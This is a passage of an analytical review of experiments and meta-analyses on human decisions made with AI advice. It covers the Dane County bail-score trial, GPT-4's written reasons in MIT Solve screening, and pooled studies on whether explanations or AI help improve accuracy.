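| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Both or neither |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Both or neither |
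| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | Known from what the person did |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Unknown |

Cases where the judge and the score agree don't affect the difference between their error rates, so only the 89 cases in the bottom row are in doubt. The judge was right about all 89 people if every one of them would have committed a new crime, and the score was right about all of them if none would have. These cases make up 9.4% of the total and could shift the difference by that much in either direction, so its possible values span about 19 percentage points.

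D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the cases decided with the score narrow that range. Each group gives a minimum for how many people the score would release who would commit a crime, and a minimum for how many it would release who would not. Because the groups are alike, the higher minimum for each number applies to both groups. For new crime, this reduces the range to 12 points.

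### What the trial found

The judge paid some attention to the score. Decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.7). With the score, the judge demanded cash bail more often in cases where the score recommended it and less often where it didn't, so the overall share of people facing cash bail stayed at about 25%.

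Ben-Michael and colleagues mostly plot their results, but Shin gives the figures for new crime in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The table shows differences per 100 cases, with 95% intervals in brackets in the top row. The lower rows show the range of differences possible given the unknown outcomes, without accounting for chance. In those rows, the last column sums the limits in the other two columns.

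| Comparison | Releases followed by a new crime | Needless cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with score, minus judge alone | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
| Score alone, minus judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Score alone, minus judge with score | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

On these figures, the judge made about four more errors per 100 cases with the score, but chance could easily explain that. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the error rate "unchanged", which is too strong, because the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about ten percentage points or larger. Even if each of the 5.6 extra agreements per 100 cases had corrected an error, a trial of this size would probably have missed the improvement.

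Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Imai's slides give outcome counts for the same 1,891 cases, but with new crime in 28% of them compared with 25% in the paper. The same calculation on the slides' counts gives 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases with the score, with an interval from 9.0 fewer to 5.5 more. The counts may differ because the paper used an updated version of an earlier dataset.

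These data are also interim. Shin writes that they cover half of the study's observations and half of the follow-up period, and serve only to illustrate the method. The journal version, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), repeats the warning in its results section, but its abstract presents the results as findings.

Seeing the score in some cases could also influence the judge's decisions in cases without it, and so hide some of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this by analysing only first arrests, and they cite earlier evidence that the score in one case didn't affect decisions in later ones.

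The score alone was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases. The additional bail would have been needless far more often than it would have prevented a bad release. The increase in needless bail is statistically clear for all three risks: missed court dates, new crime, and new violent crime. The increase in total errors is less certain, since the detailed results describe it as significant only for violent crime, while the introduction also lists missed court dates. When the score alone is compared with the judge who had the score, the range for the difference on new crime includes zero, so the trial can't establish whether the two together beat the score alone.

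Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of cases where showing the score would help. For new crime, the best rule they found was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high ratings on the other two scales. This rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

### The cost of each kind of error

Because needless bail and a release that ends in a crime seldom do equal harm, Ben-Michael and colleagues let their relative cost vary. If a bad release costs 1 and needless bail costs ℓ, the average cost per case is

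(share of bad releases) + ℓ × (share of needless bail).

Shin's figures for new crime give these differences between the score alone and the judge alone, again before any allowance for chance:

| ℓ | Score's cost minus judge's, per 100 cases | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.3 to +3.2 | Unclear |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to +8.3 | Unclear |
| 1 | +2.7 to +14.7 | Judge |
| 2 | +9.5 to +27.4 | Judge |

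The judge does better than the score alone once ℓ passes about 0.6. Someone who thinks one new crime is as bad as ten needless demands for bail (ℓ = 0.1) can't tell from these data whether to prefer the judge or the score. After allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge clearly better when ℓ is at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. They tested values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 and never found the score clearly better.

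The low threshold for violent crime results partly from how the analysis counts errors. The score recommends cash bail because of any of the three risks, but the analysis considers each risk separately. If the score recommends bail for someone who is likely to miss court but isn't violent, the violent-crime analysis counts that as needless. Only 5% of people were arrested for a new violent crime, so almost any additional recommendation for bail looks like a mistake, and the score recommended cash bail more often.

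The county also chose how cautious the recommendations would be, and could have adjusted the formula to recommend cash bail for 25% of people, as the judge did, instead of 36%. The trial is therefore better evidence against the county's cut-off than against how well the score separates risky people from safe ones.

Calling these decisions right or wrong is also a problem because cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would have committed it after paying bail too. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the crimes that bail would have prevented requires stronger assumptions.

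### Other evidence from courts

The Dane County result fits most findings elsewhere. In a March 2026 review in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They call the Dane County trial the first randomised field test of such advice on judges and describe it as reasonably powered. That seems generous for the interim data, in which only a large effect would have been detectable.

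Most of the other field evidence comes from comparing decisions before and after courts adopted a risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 such observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. A 37% reduction in odds would bring an incarceration rate of 50% down to 39%, though they call both reductions small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the reductions.

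The review found no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools. Judges often override them, and in Virginia the recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. Whether overriding helps seems to depend on the judge. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address predicted little.

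Other researchers view algorithms deciding alone more favourably. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges in their data. Their model was more complex than the Dane County points table, and they could vary how many people it released. Their estimates also come from simulations that depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

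### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024. In the prompt, they told it that it was a judge in Dane County, listed the risks to weigh, and gave it the same 12 facts about each person that go into the score. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, and then give an explanation.

Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, recommending needless cash bail substantially more often in the whole sample and in every subgroup. It made more errors overall, but following its recommendations would generally have made no clear difference to the number of bad releases. No judge saw its recommendations or explanations, so this tested the model alone.

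The prompt may have hurt the model's performance. The model had to give its answer before its explanation, so it couldn't work through the case in writing first. The prompt also omitted how often people in the county miss court or commit new crimes, and how to weigh one kind of error against the other. Without that information, a model could easily recommend bail too often.

Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not describe testing a newer model and mention language models only as a future possibility. Testing one would be fairly easy because the data are public and Shin's code accepts any set of recommendations for the same cases.

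A newer model might not predict much better from the same 12 facts. When existing pretrial tools compare a person who will offend or miss court with one who won't, they rate the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning improves on simple formulas. A language model could also use the police affidavit, which the judge may have seen but the score didn't include, but nobody has tried that on these cases.

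## Written reasons from a language model in the screening of applications

No judge saw the explanations that Llama 3 wrote for the Dane County cases, but in a 2024 experiment, people screening entries to an innovation challenge did see a language model's written reasons. The reasons made them follow the model's rejections more often, including wrong ones, and their decisions were no more accurate than with the recommendation alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that finds and funds social enterprises, and describe it in *The Narrative AI Advantage*.

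None of the 228 participants were officials, and only 72 were experts (20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates), although press articles call them all experienced evaluators. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. Still, the task closely resembles the first screening of grant or tender applications, in which someone checks each application against set criteria and rejects those that fail.

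### The entries and the recommendations

Participants screened 48 of the 531 entries to a challenge on fair access to health care. An entry had to meet five criteria to pass. MIT Solve's screeners consider three of these objective: the entry must have at least a prototype, address the challenge and depend on technology. They consider the other two subjective: the application must be complete and intelligible, and it must be good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time.

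Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, a recommendation to pass or fail the entry on each criterion, or the same recommendation with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry. Participants could open an AI-written summary of the entry in all three conditions, so they could get some help from AI even when they saw no recommendation.

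The recommendations came from GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. For each criterion, the researchers gave it the new entry and examples from the previous year that had passed and failed. They told it to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion. GPT-4 had to reason step by step and then state the probability that the entry qualified. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a fail. They chose this threshold, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries.

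The prompt printed in the paper seems to swap the labels on the passing and failing examples. This may be only a mistake in the appendix. If it isn't, GPT-4 was working from mislabelled examples.

### What the reasons changed

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions that matched GPT-4's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
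| Matched a pass (20 entries) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Matched a rejection on objective criteria (11 entries) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Matched a rejection on matters of opinion (17 entries) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of GPT-4's influence on screeners. Adding reasons made no clear difference when GPT-4 passed an entry or rejected it on objective criteria. When it rejected an entry on subjective criteria, reasons raised the share of people who agreed by about 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). The reasons therefore had the most influence where people had the least to check them against. A screener can look in the application to see whether a prototype exists, but not whether the entry deserves a reviewer's time.

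Experts seemed no less swayed by the reasons than non-experts. On those 17 entries, the reasons raised the rejection rate by about 14 points among experts and 11 points among non-experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a sign of how closely people engaged with an entry. They conclude that people who were given reasons and clicked more were more likely to override a rejection on objective criteria. But by their own coefficients, people given reasons who clicked about 2.7 times as much were 11 percentage points less likely to pass the entry (−0.394 + 0.285 = −0.109). The reasons weakened the link between clicking and rejecting but didn't reverse it.

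### Whether the decisions improved

There is no objectively right decision on an entry to an innovation challenge, so the researchers used expert judgement. In the 2025 paper, MIT Solve judges each rated six randomly chosen entries out of 48 on four qualities. If people screen well, the entries they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table shows this difference, calculated by adding the published coefficients. Average ratings were between about 3.5 and 4.

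| Rating gap between passed and rejected entries | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice helped people separate better entries from worse ones. Lane and colleagues write that people given a recommendation without reasons outperformed those who also got reasons, but the largest difference between the last two columns is only about 1.2 standard errors. They don't score GPT-4's verdicts against the ratings, so the paper can't show whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

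The team later compared the decisions with those of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on a technology consultancy's website. They counted false rejections (entries the experts would have advanced) and false passes (entries the experts would have rejected). The recommendation alone brought people's decisions closer to the experts'. Adding reasons reduced false passes but "substantially" increased false rejections, which removed the improvement. Neither Okoone nor Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, gives the error rates.

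The abstract of a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people did better with advice than without it, whether or not the advice included reasons. The versions therefore differ on whether explained advice beat no advice, but no version reports that people did better with reasons than with the recommendation alone.

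People accepted GPT-4's recommendations to pass an entry equally often with and without reasons, so almost all the extra rejections were of entries that GPT-4 had also rejected. If those rejections did not improve accuracy, at least half of them must have been wrong by the experts' standard.

Unaided participants passed 68% of the entries, while MIT Solve wanted fewer than half to go through. If the four experts were more lenient than MIT Solve's target, anything that made people stricter would have produced false rejections by their standard, even if GPT-4 had ranked the entries perfectly. The result thus partly reflects where the researchers put the threshold, as with the bail recommendations in Dane County. For an applicant, though, a false rejection is much worse than a false pass, because it ends the application, while a false pass takes some of a reviewer's time at the next stage.

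### Why a paragraph persuades

A feature attribution might show that the number of patients served counted against an entry and the prototype counted in its favour. The reader still has to interpret that. When a model writes a paragraph of reasons, it has already chosen the facts, connected them and used them to support a verdict. On a matter of opinion, it could nearly always write a similar paragraph for the opposite verdict. For example, it could truthfully describe a pilot with 40 patients as "early evidence of demand" or as "little evidence beyond a small pilot".

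The conference version attributes people's agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria. Consistency is a poor guide here. Five critical paragraphs look like five separate grounds for rejecting an entry, but they came from five prompts to the same model, which could have misread the entry the same way each time.

GPT-4's reasons ran to around 200 words, which take most of a minute to read, yet people who were given reasons took no longer over an entry than people who weren't. Some of that minute presumably came out of the time they would have spent on the application itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking in an experiment on nurses' rotas and found that explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Those participants liked the explanations,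 but accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident, so less checking doesn't always lead to more agreement.

GPT-4 is now well behind the best models. A newer one would probably give better recommendations, so following them would do less harm, but its mistakes would come with better-written reasons. Explanations can also do harm in medicine. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that they did in some situations when primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin.

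### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model generates its reasons and its verdict by the same process, one word at a time, with each word depending on those before it. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning first, so the reasoning could influence the percentage, but patterns from its training that don't appear in the reasoning could also influence it. Lane and colleagues therefore describe the reasons as plausible narratives, not as a view of the model's workings.

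The threshold is a simple example of a cause that the reasons left out. Suppose GPT-4 gave an entry a 70% chance of meeting a criterion. By that estimate the entry probably qualified, but participants would have seen a recommendation to fail it because 70% was below the researchers' threshold. The reasons could not include the threshold because the prompt did not mention it.

In 2026, researchers tested language models more generally and found that the models' written explanations were mostly not enough to account for their answers. Larger and more accurate models did hardly any better.

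The tool's reasons can also be wrong when its verdict is right. MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its real screening, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 entries that the tool had passed or failed. People agreed with 70 of the verdicts. But for 53% of the entries that both the tool and people had rejected, people found at least one of the tool's stated reasons incorrect. A reviewer who overrode the tool whenever they found a wrong reason would have reversed about half of the rejections that people agreed with.

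False reasons for a decision are a problem for a public body even when the decision is right, because the applicant may receive them in a refusal letter and appeal against them. The reviewers judged 63% of the tool's overall written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve decided it was not ready to send them.

### Other ways to present the advice

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Several screeners in the experiment asked for this in interviews afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) proposed designs like this, which make people think before they can accept advice ("cognitive forcing"), and found that they can reduce overreliance. The protection is only partial, though. In the student dropout experiment, everyone committed to an answer first, and people still often switched from a right answer to the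 AI's wrong one.

In MIT Solve's ordinary procedure, two people screen each entry separately and meet only if they disagree. If both read the same paragraph from the same model, they may make the same mistake and, because they agree, never meet to discuss it. If only one of them sees the AI's advice, the other remains an independent check, much as in the method that Berger and colleagues simulated with book and beer reviews.

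According to Okoone, the researchers also suggest showing reasons for accepting an entry beside reasons for rejecting it. In the main experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's top two answers did not make people significantly more accurate. Showing both sets of reasons keeps the reader from seeing only one side, but the reader would still have to check the facts in them against the application to judge which side is right.

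Another option is for the model to point out something that needs attention without giving a conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* calls this an attention signal, as when a hospital system warns that a patient's condition is getting worse without naming a diagnosis or a treatment. A grants officer might see a note that the budget gives two different figures for staff costs. The officer has no verdict to defer to and can check the note in seconds. The risk instead is that officers may assume applications without a note are sound.

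Lane and colleagues would like screeners to be able to question the model and use it as a sounding board, though they accept that this could take more time and effort on each entry. In their study, everyone who saw advice on an entry saw the same fixed text and could not ask about it, so they did not test this idea.

Officials often have to write their own reasons, and AI explanations may not help with that either. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people reporting illegal content to online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Conventional explanations sped up decisions when the AI was right. But people who saw them wrote reasons for their reports that were no better than those of people working unaided, and could be worse.

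None of these tests involved public officials. MIT Solve's own remedy, which has gone furthest in practice, was to divide the work between the tool and staff instead of explaining the tool's decisions. The tool now passes or fails only the clearer entries and marks the rest "To Review" for staff to decide. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of those, depending on the challenge. In the audit, reviewers agreed with the tool on 70 of 80 entries. That rate makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because the audit left out the doubtful cases. Of the ten disagreements, eight were entries the tool had passed and people would have failed. Only the tool had failed the other two, and on a second look the reviewers decided it had been right about one of them.

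A research funder has tested a similar division of labour on grant applications. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that, on more than 200 past applications, an AI matched generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that eventually won funding. Ranking a whole pool with the AI cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. But only proposals that people had shortlisted could win funding, so the test can't detect good applications that the reviewers and the AI would both have turned down. To find those, a funder would have to send a random sample of rejected applications to full review.

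## What the experiments show when pooled

Heatmaps made factory inspectors more accurate, while lists of risk factors seem to have made employment counsellors worse at judging some graduates, so people can cite single experiments for or against explanations. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Haag averaged experiments that compared explained advice with advice alone or with no support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, averaged experiments that scored people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Explanations improve decisions very little beyond what advice alone does. People with AI do better than people unaided, but on average they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

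### How a meta-analysis weights studies

Experiments score people in different ways, so researchers first convert each result to a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. They then weight each result by 1 divided by its variance, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, so more precise results count for more. For a small effect and two equal groups, the variance is about 4 divided by the number of participants. An experiment with 400 people (variance 0.01) therefore counts four times as much as one with 100 (0.04). This weighting suits experiments that all estimate the same effect, but explanations may work better on some tasks than others. A random-effects model accounts for such differences by adding the same amount to every variance. If it adds 0.04, the variances become 0.05 and 0.08, and the larger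 experiment counts only 1.6 times as much. Both meta-analyses used such a model, so their results are averages over different settings and don't predict the effect in any one office.

### What an explanation adds to advice

Haag found 27 articles reporting 33 experiments in which each participant worked under only one condition and each decision was either right or wrong. The comparison with no support included about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with advice only included about 7,700.

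| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

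An effect of 0.09 is small. In the Dutch immigration experiment, scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 2.9 correct decisions out of 30. With that spread, an effect of 0.09 is about a quarter of a correct decision in 30, or one more correct decision in every 115. An effect of 0.05 is one more in about 210. Explained advice as a whole, at 0.52, adds about one and a half correct decisions in 30, so nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself rather than the explanation.

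The conversion from effect size to number of decisions depends on how many cases each person decides. Scores on 10 cases vary more by chance than scores on 30, so the same gain in accuracy is a smaller effect when divided by the spread. If chance produces all of the spread, a one-percentage-point gain for someone who is right 80% of the time is an effect of about 0.14 on 30 cases and about 0.08 on 10. An average effect of 0.09 could therefore correspond to somewhat more than one decision in 115 if most of the experiments were short.

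Even this small effect may be an overestimate, because the benefits were larger in the weaker experiments. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in experiments at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, a trend that chance would seldom produce (*p* = 0.02). Only four experiments were at high risk, but without them the overall average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Haag also counted an experiment as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan, so selective reporting could have raised even the low-risk average.

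The average effect is near zero. Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of these experiments, but a good deal of difference, for better or worse, in a few. Haag's figures imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across the 68 comparisons, so it might be 0.4 in one setting and −0.2 in another. Most of this variation came from five comparisons. Removing them only raises the average from 0.09 to 0.10, so their effects must have largely cancelled out.

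The kind of explanation doesn't account for the differences. Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the averages for the three kinds don't differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that either could be better than feature attributions. Haag's counterfactual group also included short rules like those in the recidivism experiment.

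Haag suspects that an explanation's effect depends on whether it suits the task. That fits the success of heatmaps on circuit boards and the failure of highlighted words on book reviews, but Haag had no data to test it. The meta-analysis also combines advice-only groups that saw a confidence score with the recommendation and advice-only groups that did not. Seeing a confidence score can leave less for an explanation to add.

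### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues asked a broader question, using only experiments that scored people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments showed augmentation on average, since people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did not show complementarity, since people with AI did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

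The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outscored the AI alone, people with AI did better than both, by 0.46. When the AI outscored people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54, although it still beat unaided people by 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both:

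| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When classifying the bird photographs, participants must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's, because they got 90% right. If they had followed the AI on a random share of the photographs, their accuracy would have been between the AI's 73% and the 81% they achieved alone. In every 100 photographs, the AI made 27 mistakes and the participants made 10 with its help, so they corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes, and more if they introduced any of their own.

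Participants didn't need skill at judging when to follow the AI to score 69% on the hotel reviews. They would have scored the same by following it on a random 78% of the reviews and deciding the rest alone, and higher by following it on all of them.

The AI's help could have improved accuracy about as much on the hotel reviews as on the birds. If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, someone who always picks the right answer when the two differ would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. That is 14 points above the more accurate of the two working alone for the birds, and 15 points above for the reviews. Participants with the AI's help scored nine points above that baseline on the birds and four points below it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Unaided participants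 did little better than guessing on the reviews, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in this meta-analysis. Its evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares experiments that provided explanations with separate experiments that didn't, and these may have used different tasks and systems. Haag compared groups within the same experiment. In both analyses, explanations have at most a small effect on average.

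The type of task did matter. When participants chose among fixed options, as an official does when granting or refusing a permit, people with AI scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher, though with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance.

### How far to trust the shortfall

Part of the shortfall could come from how Vaccaro and colleagues measured it. They compared people using the AI with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, and a score can be higher by luck. Suppose all three are right 80% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two separate scores will average about 81.7%, so the combination will appear 1.7 points worse although it is just as good. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points,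 that is an effect of −0.17, not far from the reported −0.23.

This distortion can't explain the whole pattern, though. Luck matters most when people and the AI are about equally good. If the AI is ten points better, it will almost always have the higher score, and the distortion nearly disappears. The shortfall of 0.54 where the AI was better is also too large to come from luck alone. Where people had the higher score, some of their lead was probably luck too, so the 0.46 gain from adding AI is probably an underestimate.

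A more important limit is that in over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. In most vignette experiments, the participant and the AI also see the same facts, which may remove one of the best reasons for involving a person, namely that they might know something the AI doesn't.

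The estimated gain over unaided people, 0.64, may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as one would expect if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better party.

### Stronger systems

Most of the systems in these experiments are much less capable than those of late 2026, so it matters whether the shortfall has shrunk. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which was an early hint that the shortfall might shrink.

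An update covering generative AI does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI did better than unaided people by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20. The shortfall is based on a small part of the literature, because only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. An agent built on another company's model rechecked the results from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes, but a sample that small could miss a moderate error rate.

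The most hopeful finding from 2024 did not clearly recur in the update. People with AI did much better than unaided people when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. In that second case, complementarity requires people with AI to beat unaided people. Fluent answers from a language model may be harder to reject than the bare predictions of older systems, even for someone who knows the subject better, but the update doesn't test this explanation.

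Vaccaro and colleagues did find that AI helped people more in experiments where the AI explained itself (*p* = 0.002). This doesn't contradict Haag, because the baseline was people without AI. The experiments with explanations may also have used better systems or more suitable tasks, which would produce larger gains even if the explanations did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

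Clinical studies show similar results. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

The accuracy formula shows why better systems make complementarity harder to reach. For an official who catches half of the AI's errors, the table gives the share of correct recommendations the official can reject before doing worse than the AI alone.

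| Accuracy of the AI | Most that a perfect checker could add | Right recommendations the official can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27 points | 18% |
| 90% | 10 points | 5.6% |
| 98% | 2 points | 1.0% |

Even with heatmaps, the factory inspectors rejected 1.4% of the AI's correct advice. They outperformed a very accurate AI only because they also caught nearly all of its errors, which few officials could do when assessing a benefits claim or the risk of reoffending. So as systems improve, augmentation becomes easier because officials gain more by simply agreeing, but complementarity requires them to judge almost perfectly when to disagree.

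The relevant measure is accuracy on the agency's own cases. Officials could still improve it considerably if those cases depend on facts the system never received.

### Conversation instead of fixed advice

The result was more favourable in a study where people could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. With GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, they gained about 24 points and outscored the chatbot. With a small Llama model that scored only 39%, they still gained about 16 points.

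People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying. Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to the conversation, where a person can supply a missing step or notice a mistake and ask again. Some of the gain could also come from the AI getting several attempts at a question. The questions were short and had definite answers, and neither chatbot is close to the current best, so the gap between people and AI would probably be much wider now.

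Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to the data Bansal and colleagues collected on reviews and law school questions, where the advice was fixed. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Overall, people with the advice achieved 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing the better of the two answers.

The reanalysis also weakens the original finding that people with AI did better than either people alone or AI alone on all three tasks. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the possibility that different questions might have given different results, the finding still held for the two kinds of review but not for the law school test, which had only 20 questions.

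### Dividing the cases

An office can keep officials from overriding good AI advice by dividing the work between them and the AI in advance. The AI might decide some cases and leave the rest to officials, or it might check the documents while an official judges whether the applicant's account is credible.

Suppose an AI is confident about 70% of cases and gets 98% of those right, but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 86.6%. Officials who are right 80% of the time are less accurate than the AI overall, but if they decide the cases the AI is unsure about, and get 80% of those right, the office's accuracy rises to 92.6%. The officials only need to be better than the AI on the cases they receive. If they also find those cases difficult and get only 55% right, the office's accuracy falls to 85.1%, which is lower than if the AI had decided every case.

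Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis fixed the division of work between person and AI beforehand. In those three, the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22 on average, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) includes zero. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with larger gains over unaided people (*p* = 0.005) and better results relative to the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). As with explanations, the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

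MIT Solve uses a screening tool that decides the clearer entries and leaves the others to staff. A public body that did the same would have to make someone responsible for the cases that no official had read.

### Pooling independent judgements

Another approach is to have people and AI judge each case separately and then combine their answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 written cases. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list up to five diagnoses for the same cases, and then simulated groups of different sizes without showing any physician a model's answer.

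To combine the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. They weighted each source by its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Suppose a physician lists heart failure and then pneumonia, while a model lists a blood clot in the lung and then heart failure. With equal weights, heart failure comes first with 1.5 points, followed by the clot with 1 and pneumonia with 0.5.

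Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate. The five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician to a model still improved its accuracy because physicians and models missed different cases. The models left the right diagnosis off 34% to 54% of their lists, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they seldom chose the same one, so pooling their answers gave more weight to right diagnoses than to wrong ones.

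That advantage would be smaller for many official decisions, because most permit applications have only two possible outcomes, while a diagnosis can be any of thousands. If an official and an AI are both wrong about whether to grant a permit, they must have given the same wrong answer, so pooling their answers will keep the error. If they disagree, somebody has to break the tie. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the benefit held particularly for open-ended questions, though a member of the team also suggests using the approach in the legal system.

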